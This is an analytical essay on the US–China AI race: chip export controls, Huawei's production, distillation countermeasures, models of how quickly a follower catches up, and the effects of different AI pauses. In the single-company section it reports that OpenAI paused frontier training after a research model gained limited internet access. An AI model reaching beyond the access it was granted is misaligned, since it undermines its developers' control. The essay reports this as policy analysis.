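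Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason (Reuters, republished in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). If each chip cost about 30,000 dollars, Nvidia sold about 80,000 that quarter, which is roughly as much compute as Huawei produces in a month.

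Two days later a new American rule on remote access to advanced chips came into force. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in other countries, particularly in South-East Asia. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, counted across connected data centres. Sites that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

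The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American companies. It formally cancels most of the Biden administration's worldwide system. The change could significantly affect companies such as Moonshot AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China and relied on them to train its Kimi K3 model. The company has since dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

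### Evidence that the controls slow China

The clearest evidence of the effect of export controls comes from manufacturing. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines by July 2022, so the controls have not stopped progress. But ICLE, an American law and economics centre, cites an estimate by the analyst Gregory Allen that the controls held SMIC's output of these chips to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned.

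Huawei's 950PR, which makes up half of the company's production this year, uses slower memory because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, used logic made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Huawei therefore produced more in 2025 than China could have made alone.

Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Smuggling is further evidence that domestic chips do not meet demand. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI treats as a sign of chip smuggling.

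None of this shows how far behind China would be without the controls. Chinese chipmakers were already several years behind TSMC in 2022, and Nvidia might lead Huawei in an open market too. But without the controls, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. The controls have almost certainly reduced China's installed compute, but their effect on the quality of Chinese chips is harder to measure.

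### The self-sufficiency argument

Critics argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their orders pay for its research. Their engineers also find faults in Huawei's software, which makes its next system better. Epoch AI accepts that this could happen but thinks the process is at an early stage.

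China's shift to domestic chips is well under way. By one estimate reported by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market falls from 66 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in 2025 and 8 per cent in 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply 90 per cent of the market, and their shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 per cent this year.

China's supply of AI chips could shrink even as Chinese firms gain market share. China obtained about 4 million AI chips in 2025, of which Chinese firms supplied roughly 1.6 million. Growth of 83 per cent would raise the Chinese firms' supply to about 3 million. If that were 90 per cent of the market, China would obtain 3.3 million chips in total, about a sixth fewer than in 2025. The computing power it obtained would fall by a larger proportion, because the missing Nvidia chips are faster than the Chinese chips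 that replace them.

The Chinese government would probably want its own chip industry even if the United States removed every restriction. In September 2025 its internet regulator ordered large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. Parekh writes that the government has recently been blocking Nvidia imports. American controls make this policy easier to justify.

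Controls also cost American companies money that they could spend on research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip firms about 77 billion dollars in sales in the first year. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would together gain about 62 billion, while mainland Chinese firms would gain only 9 billion. Such a break would therefore harm the United States much more than the democracies as a group.

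The self-sufficiency argument is weak for a pause of two to five years, because China cannot replace its missing lithography machines and memory that quickly. It is stronger for a pause that lasts well into the 2030s, when Chinese companies might have EUV machines and a decade of experience with their own software. One contributor to the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 for this reason. That is an informal judgement, and after developing a working EUV machine, China would still have to build many more and learn to run them reliably.

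### A conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the democracies' supply of new AI chips. TSMC has one factory running in Arizona, but *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes continuing problems there with staff training, permits and suppliers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. China would gain little by capturing what remained, since TSMC's advantage lies largely in its engineers. But China's own factories would keep running unless the United States bombed them, although a blockade would hamper them.

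China would then produce a much larger share of the world's new AI chips, but it would take far longer to overtake the United States in installed compute. If China has at least 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States has seven times as many, the difference is at least 12 million. Huawei would need more than a decade to close that gap at 1 million a year, though American chips would wear out in the meantime. It could close a gap of that size in about a year at the 12 to 18 million a year that Epoch AI considers possible in 2030. The same war could therefore damage the democracies' position far more in the 2030s than now, unless they had built enough factories outside Taiwan.

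China's wider economy, however, is more exposed than America's to disruptions in chip supply. Epoch AI traced chips through the industries that use them and found China's exposure to be 2.7 times as high, which gives China a strong reason to avoid a war. Lawfare suggests that export controls may be weakening a related deterrent, the "silicon shield", because China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's best factories if it cannot buy their chips anyway. The deterrent would be weaker still if China became independent of Taiwan before the United States did.

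### What a fixed time lag means

Saying that Huawei is four years behind and that it produces 25 times less compute describes the same gap in two ways. Suppose the leader's production grows g times a year and the follower reaches each level L years later. The follower then makes what the leader made L years ago, and the ratio between them is

R = g^L

With a ratio of 25 and a lag of four years, g is the fourth root of 25, or about 2.2. Other figures are fairly close. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia implies growth of 2.1 times a year from 2026 to 2028, and worldwide sales of AI compute have been growing by about 2.5 times a year.

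A four-year lag produces such a large ratio only because growth is so fast. If the leader's growth slowed to a factor of 1.3 a year and the lag stayed at four years, the follower would keep growing by a factor of 2.2 a year for four more years, as it repeated the leader's earlier expansion, and then slow to 1.3.

| Years after the leader slows | Ratio of leader's to follower's production |
|---|---|
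| 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.9 |

If growth on both sides instead slowed to 1.3 times a year at the same moment, the ratio would stay at 25 and the lag would grow to about 12 years. Whether the ratio holds depends on why growth slows. An agreement that limited both countries' chip factories could preserve it. But if American companies ran out of money or cut their orders, Huawei could keep expanding as fast as its supplies of memory and machines allowed.

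Epoch AI's projections suggest that Huawei's lag behind Nvidia will change. If Huawei produced 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028, it would be almost six years behind, assuming output grows 2.2-fold a year. In its best case for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Nvidia produced between 2025 and 2026, and so would be four to five years behind.

A pause that stopped only the training of more capable models could therefore widen the United States' lead in compute. If chip production continued and China could no longer import Nvidia's chips, the American lead in installed compute would rise from about seven to one towards the 25-to-one ratio in production. If both countries stopped adding chips, the lead would stay near seven to one. If only the United States stopped adding chips, China would catch up in about five years if its installed compute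 grew by half each year, or in less than three if it doubled each year.

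## How a follower catches up when the leader stops

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only a few months ahead. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would have a small gap to close. How long that took would depend on how much of their progress comes from their own research and how much from diffusion, meaning the spread of methods and results from the leading AI developers to those behind. Ding uses "diffusion" differently, for the adoption of AI across an economy.

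### The gap between the best models

Differences in test scores make the American lead look tiny. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 per cent and calls this the lowest on record, though at least one earlier measure showed a smaller gap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford's figures for Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model's rating was 9.3 per cent above the best Chinese model's in January 2024, but only 1.7 per cent above it in February 2025.

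Such percentages are hard to interpret. Chatbot Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so only differences in points are meaningful. If the leading model has a rating of 1,400, a lead of 1.7 per cent is about 24 points, and people prefer its answer about 53 times in 100. On ordinary tests, gaps shrink partly because the questions become too easy. The American lead on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, when the best models were already answering about 90 per cent of questions correctly.

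The gap is wider on harder practical work. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. The best American model did better on almost every test, and it solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The lag, meaning the time since the leader was where the follower is now, is the more useful measure for a pause. Epoch AI estimates the lag with a capability index that puts many tests of different difficulty on one scale. In January 2026 Epoch reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Parekh relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, on internal discussions at DeepSeek in October 2026. Researchers there put the lag at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if Chinese developers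 could no longer train on the outputs of American models.

A lag of about half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026, but it covers only released models. If American developers keep stronger models for internal use, their true lead is longer.

### Why a large lead in chips gives a small lead in models

Training one model takes only part of a country's compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer. CSIS judged that China could match training runs on about 100,000 chips and possibly keep pace as runs grew to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends continue, it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, which China would find much harder to gather. Training runs may reach that size soon. Colossus 2, the largest American data centre,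 already has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of China's estimated total.

Extra compute also brings diminishing returns in research, because research does not divide perfectly among more machines. Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Several competing companies share the American total, and Parrack estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. This might make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast.

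Much of the remaining American compute runs existing models for customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees. A country with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many, even if its rival's models are just as good. Tests of the best models do not measure this advantage.

Falling costs help followers too. Abiri reports that training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost 4.6 million dollars that year and 450,000 dollars two years later. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and its reported training cost was 6 million dollars, compared with roughly 100 million for American competitors. Abiri acknowledges that DeepSeek's figure leaves out much of the cost of developing the model, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's savings. But a developer who knows that something is possible,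 and roughly how, can avoid many of the failed experiments the first developer paid for.

Open publication also spreads knowledge. Developers released 65.7 per cent of new foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) as open source in 2023, up from 44.4 per cent in 2022. Anyone can study or modify these models. Leaks spread knowledge too. After Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, programmers soon built many other models from it. American companies now keep most of their best methods secret, so China probably learns less from the United States in these ways than it used to.

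China's strategy, which Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls "fast follow", takes advantage of all this. China expects to need about ten years to match American chip production. Until then it accepts being somewhat behind, and hopes that smuggled chips and copied advances will keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Most current estimates put the gap at less than that.

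In a LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that China's present lag is a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and an American part, which includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets, returning researchers, training materials that Chinese companies buy, and distillation. Much of the American part would stop growing if American developers stopped making progress. They consider distillation especially important because it plausibly contributes a lot and American companies can act to limit it.

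### Distillation and the measures against it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the good ones. The weaker model learns from finished solutions instead of finding them by trial and error, which would take far more compute.

Distillation mainly transfers skills that the stronger model already has, so it can bring a follower close to the frontier but does little to take it further. It also requires access to the stronger model. A company that paused its research but kept selling its existing models would still leave them open to distillation.

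US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also attribute the small gap to Chinese developers having learned to do more with less compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Parekh writes that, according to Chinese researchers, the companies' newest models put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. Two months later, the American rule on remote access threatened the supply of rented Nvidia chips, the other main source of help.

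The measures seem to be having some effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not finished it. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

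This is early evidence, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. The two sets of restrictions also came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to any delay. Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter of the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned for GLM-5.5. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, better methods can offset part of the loss.

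### Gan's model of catch-up time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the clearest account of what happens when a leader stops and a follower does not. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's capability grows each month by

a + δG

Here *a* is the constant amount of progress the follower makes each month through its own research, G is the gap between the leader and the follower, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion adds a lot when the follower is far behind, because there is plenty to copy, and almost nothing when it has nearly caught up.

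If the leader halts, the follower reaches its level after

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap at the moment of the halt and ln is the natural logarithm. T* is the catch-up time.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader. If one unit is the progress it makes in a month at that pace, the gap is 6 units. If its own research provides 0.2 units a month, diffusion must provide the other 0.8, which makes δ about 0.133. The formula then gives a catch-up time of 12 months.

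| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months. The rest takes another six months, because there is less and less to copy and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If it had kept pace through its own research alone, it would have continued at the same speed and caught up in six months.

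The 12 months is an assumption, however. Gan takes both the lead of four to eight months and the catch-up time of about a year from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and then calculates how much diffusion would make them consistent. Diffusion must account for about 80 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94 per cent if it is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight. Gan says that these inputs are illustrative judgements and that nobody has measured the diffusion share directly. The model shows how a six-month lead could last a year, but it is not evidence that the American lead would last that long.

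### Catch-up time during a mutual pause

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same. But if they keep installing chips, either could make faster progress after breaking the agreement. Gan's full model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so after two years a country would have 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast.

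A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Over those two years, a country watching its rival's models would see no change in the gap, but its time to react to cheating would fall by about half.

The answer also depends heavily on how good the follower's own research is. The next table shows Gan's results for followers that all start six months behind, with each follower's research speed given as a percentage of the leader's at the same level of capability.

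| Follower's research speed | Progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | After 1 year of pause | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The last row shows a follower with as much compute as the leader. It needs only 4.4 months even at the start, because it does not depend on copying and its research never slows down.

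China probably belongs in the middle of this table. In Gan's main example, the follower has 13 per cent of the leader's research speed, which in the model corresponds to 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. China has about 14 per cent of America's compute, and by Parrack's estimate a leading Chinese company has almost 30 per cent as much as a leading American one. Under Gan's square-root rule, those shares correspond to 38 and 53 per cent of the leader's research speed. The catch-up time at the start of a pause would then be seven or eight months rather than twelve.

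These compute figures may overstate China's own research because they include smuggled and rented chips, which China may find harder to get, and ignore the weakness of Huawei's software. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misjudge what Beijing can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. But China has so many leading AI researchers that it is unlikely to do research as slowly as the follower in Gan's main example.

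### Weaker diffusion and slower compute growth

Gan also tests how the catch-up time changes if the follower loses some of its advantages when the leader stops. The last row of the table follows from Gan's equation with diffusion set to zero.

| Change to the follower in Gan's main example | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
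| Diffusion is half as strong | 14.9 months |
| No diffusion at all | About 20 months |

Diffusion provides four fifths of the follower's progress, but halving it adds only three months to the catch-up. This is because diffusion matters most at the beginning, when it quickly closes most of the gap. The last part of the catch-up depends on the follower's own research, which better security at American companies would not slow.

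Measures against distillation would help more if they began well before the pause, because the lead would have time to grow. While the leader is still moving, the gap settles at the size where the follower's total rate of progress matches the leader's. In the simple version of the model, the resulting lead is inversely proportional to the diffusion rate δ. DeepSeek's researchers thought that the lag, between three and six months with distillation, could rise to nine without it. If the gap would settle at nine months, distillation accounts for between a third and two thirds of all diffusion.

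If the lead grew from six to nine months in this way, the follower would need about 18 months to catch up instead of 12, or slightly less if its compute kept growing. The lead would take more than a year to grow that much, so a government that expected to pause in 2028 would have good reason to restrict distillation in 2026.

Compute growth matters more the longer a mutual pause lasts. Gan assumes the follower's compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, which is much faster than China's own chip production can support. If the follower's compute grew by half each year and Gan's other inputs stayed the same, the catch-up time would be about 14 months at the start of the pause, 13 after one year and 11 after two. If neither side added any chips, it would stay at about 15 months.

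Given these results, Gan's main example probably overstates both how long the catch-up time is at the start and how quickly it shrinks. For a pause starting soon, a fair range for the catch-up time is about 6 to 15 months, depending mostly on how much good research Chinese developers can do without American models to learn from.

### What catching up would mean

A follower that overtakes a paused leader does not necessarily stay ahead. Gan considers a leader that pauses for three years while the follower continues. The follower overtakes the leader, but then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader has meanwhile accumulated compute. When it restarts, it takes less than four months to reach the model's final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and gets there before the follower.

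This result is sensitive to the assumption that the follower's research is very slow. It also assumes that the leader keeps buying chips for three years without being able to train better models on them. But it supports Parrack's view that compute is a more durable advantage than a few months of research. The follower's temporary lead would matter most if the follower could use it to do something irreversible before the leader recovered.

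The leader could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model it stays ahead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main example, that takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The requirement rises in proportion to the follower's compute, to about 7 per cent if the follower has a seventh as much as the leader and 14 per cent if it has two sevenths. In effect, the leader has to match the follower's own research effort. But if it did only that, the two would end up almost level, and the leader would have no time to respond if it had underestimated the follower.

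### Carlsmith's arithmetic

A different calculation starts from compute. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so reaching a given level of capability takes less compute each year. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute required halves about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a leader stops and a rival with less compute keeps improving its methods, the rival reaches the leader's level after

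T = h × log₂(C ÷ c)

months, where h is the halving time, C is the leader's compute and c is the rival's. An actor with 10 per cent of the compute needs 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. One with 1 per cent needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

| Halving time | Rival with one seventh of the compute | With 10% | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
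| 8 months | 1.9 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.3 years | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 16 months | 3.7 years | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |

The calculation holds the rival's compute constant. If that compute also grew by half each year, a rival starting with 10 per cent would need about 19 months to catch up, and one starting with 1 per cent would need just over three years.

The table gives longer times for China than Gan's model because Carlsmith assumes that the rival has to make up for the whole difference in compute through better methods. But Chinese developers are only about six months behind with a seventh of America's compute, so diffusion and concentrated training runs have already made up for most of the difference. Carlsmith's calculation is more useful for a smaller state or a secret project far from the frontier with limited access to advanced chips.

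### Whether the halving time would hold during a pause

Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023, so their estimate is getting old. Abiri reports a fall in the cost of training a model like GPT-3 that amounts to a halving about every 7 months, partly because chips became cheaper. Later work by Epoch AI, using test scores from newer models, found somewhat faster progress than the 2024 study, but the results were broadly consistent. A halving time of 8 months is still a reasonable central estimate, though the shorter end of the range is now more plausible than before.

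Those averages may not apply to an actor with little compute. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT attributed most of the gains since 2012 to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and found that its advantage over older designs grows with compute. They also found that gains in small models had been much slower than the usual estimates imply. If so, a rival with 1 per cent of the leader's compute would need more than four and a half years to catch up.

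Some research suggests that progress depends on rare breakthroughs, such as the transformer, which Google researchers invented in 2017, as well as steady improvement. If the leading American companies stopped their research, a follower would have fewer breakthroughs to borrow.

Carlsmith expects progress in methods to slow if a pause greatly reduces the number of people working on AI capabilities and the compute available for their experiments. A pause by the United States alone would remove only part of the world's research, because China would keep its researchers and people in other countries would go on publishing. Parrack's estimate implies that a leading Chinese company's research is about half as fast as an American one's. If the Chinese company had to rely on that research alone, the halving time would roughly double to 16 months, and a rival with 10 per cent of the compute would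 need 4.4 years to catch up.

Automation could have the opposite effect. AI models already do part of the work of AI research, and a follower could keep using existing models for this during a pause. Carlsmith notes that automated research might make methods improve faster than they ever have. The risk is larger if the pause begins late, because the models already available to the follower would be better at research. Automation also makes a halving time estimated from human research before 2023 a weak guide to a pause in the late 2020s.

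### Whether any lead lasts

Some writers doubt that a lead in AI is worth protecting. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises the belief that countries should give up safety rules to win an AI race. That belief rests partly on the premise that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Those who accept this premise expect high costs, chip export controls and customers' reluctance to switch products to hold rivals back. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese models nearly closed in 13 months, even though the United States had about ten times China's computing infrastructure and attracted almost 12 times as much private investment in AI in 2024.

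The conclusion does not quite follow from this evidence. Abiri's figures end in early 2025 and come from tests on which the best models already scored near the maximum. Since then, Chinese developers have stayed close behind but have not caught up, and every model at the top of Epoch AI's index was American through at least the start of 2026. Each advantage lasts only months, but a leader that keeps gaining new ones can stay ahead for years.

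If rivals quickly copy whatever the leader builds, as Abiri argues, racing gains less than its supporters think, and a country that slows down gives up less. But a leader that stops also stops replacing the advantages it loses. Rapid copying therefore makes a long unilateral pause riskier, because rivals can close the whole gap.

Rhodium Group also doubts that leads are permanent, and calls it hubris for Washington to believe that the United States could "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier research. Anthropic is more confident, but only if the democracies stop helping China to catch up. It argues that their main task is to avoid squandering their lead in compute.

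The best reply to Abiri is that a lead may not need to last long. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a crucial period in 2027 and 2028, when AI systems would begin to improve themselves very quickly and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be trying to catch up. On this view, the United States only has to be ahead until that period ends, so it does not matter if China matches its chips or models in the 2030s.

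The reply depends on a short transition from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts. The forecasts Gan cites for this transition have medians of 9 to 18 months, but they also give a 10 per cent chance that it takes longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. A six-month lead would matter very little if it shrank to nothing during a slow transition. The reply also assumes that rapid self-improvement will happen at all, which people who expect AI to spread through the economy like earlier technologies do not accept.

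A pause would delay this period. A two-year delay would move it to about 2029 or 2030, when Epoch AI still expects Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia. A ten-year delay would move it to the late 2030s, after the date by which China hopes to match American chip production. By then the United States might no longer have the compute lead that the forecast relies on.

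## How the effect depends on the kind and length of pause

A two-year pause could put China ahead in AI models if only the United States paused, but could leave the gap unchanged if both countries did. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, sorted an American president's options by speed. The president could race, slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China, do that and also hold China back, agree with China on a verified slowdown, or agree with China to shut down frontier development. A company can also stop by itself, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

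| Who stops | What freezes | What keeps growing | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own frontier training | Every other developer | Its competitors, many of them American |
| The United States | American frontier models | Chinese models, both economies, chip stocks | China |
| Democracies, with tighter chip controls | Their frontier models and much of China's chip supply | Chinese research, on fewer chips | China in models, democracies in chips |
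| The United States and China | Frontier models in both | Both economies, and chip stocks unless the deal covers them | China in output, the United States in chips |

### A single company

OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access. The halt applied only to OpenAI and lasted eleven days, about 6 per cent of a six-month lead, so China could have gained very little even if OpenAI had been the only American developer at the frontier.

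A country's lead depends on its best developer, so one company's pause can shrink that lead only until a domestic competitor catches up. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of China and three months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If the leader stops for a year, the competitor overtakes it after three months. The American lead over China shrinks to three months and stays there.

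The company itself loses much more, since customers and researchers can move to competitors within weeks. That gives people at these companies a reason to want rules that apply to every company. A report by IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

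### The United States alone

If the whole United States paused, no American competitor would take over the lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would then catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a worldwide halt. Their estimate is at the short end of the 6 to 15 months that Gan's model of catch-up implies.

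Kokotajlo is less worried about the United States acting first. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

He is probably right about the first year, when Chinese developers would be running out of American work to copy. After that they would still have their own research, which may be 40 to 50 per cent as fast as America's. If they caught up after about a year, a five-year American pause would leave them ahead by as much progress as America now makes in one and a half to two years, and by more if their chip supply grew quickly.

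In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that a realistic pause would not cover every country and would restrict training but not chip production. Researchers would move to countries without a pause, whose governments would use the opportunity to get ahead. Meanwhile, companies would accumulate hardware, so AI capabilities would jump when the pause ended. She also thought safety research would suffer if researchers could test their ideas only on weaker models.

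Belrose's argument about researchers and rival governments applies well to a long American pause. Her argument about hardware has different implications for the balance between democracies and autocracies, because most of the chips that accumulated during the pause would be American. The jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended might be dangerous, but it would help the United States recover its lead.

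Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a position between Belrose's and MIRI's in *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was unsure whether a partial pause would be good. He expected broader support for a pause triggered by conditions that companies and governments set in advance, such as a model showing a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards. A leader that makes such a commitment does not have to give up any of its lead until the conditions are met.

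### Democracies behind tighter chip controls

Democracies could pause for longer if they first slowed China down. Anthropic thinks that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls. In the simple version of Gan's model, a lead allows a pause roughly 1.4 to 2 times as long as the lead itself, depending on how much of China's progress comes from its own research. A lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore allow a pause of about one and a half to four years.

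The controls have to come well before the pause. Even if Chinese developers made no progress, American developers would need 18 months at their normal pace to turn a six-month lead into a 24-month one. If Chinese developers advanced at half the American pace, it would take three years.

Amodei's plan to pace the frontier follows a similar order. He has long hoped that democracies could turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage. Amadori and colleagues quote his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he calls this result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher they quote, would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

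This approach gives the democracies the best chance of keeping their lead through a pause of one to three years, if the controls hold. But it depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan continuing to cooperate, and it could fail if China retaliates effectively, as it did with rare earths in 2025. It could also escalate. Kokotajlo's version, which he calls "fight China", ranges from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. A government that started with export controls and found them too weak would be under pressure to go further.

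### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Their draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform:

- The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
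- Coalition members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and move them to monitored sites.
- Laws would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect.
- People could go on using existing AI models.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap. About 1,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could complete the largest permitted run in a month, and China has perhaps 2 million H100-equivalents. Under this agreement, America's much larger data centres would therefore give it almost no advantage in training new models, but would still let it run about seven times as many copies of existing models as China.

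Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI. They also accept that verification could leak secrets and that the agreement would create some new routes to authoritarian control, though they think there would be fewer than exist now. They think even a 10 per cent risk of extinction would justify these drawbacks.

A treaty between only two countries would not last either. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to reach the frontier within a couple of years, so they propose using sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of AI projects against countries that do not join.

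One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan proposed going further and destroying advanced chip factories, EUV machines and the equipment that makes them. If the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years. The destruction would make a halt much harder to reverse, but it would also remove the democracies' largest advantage over China, since both sides would have to rebuild from close to zero. Kokotajlo replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world where nobody else had many.

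### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as a year-by-year story. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. The two countries briefly stop frontier training, then let AI improve slowly under joint supervision. They pause again in 2035, when models match the best human experts, and use these models for safety research before going on to superintelligence in 2040.

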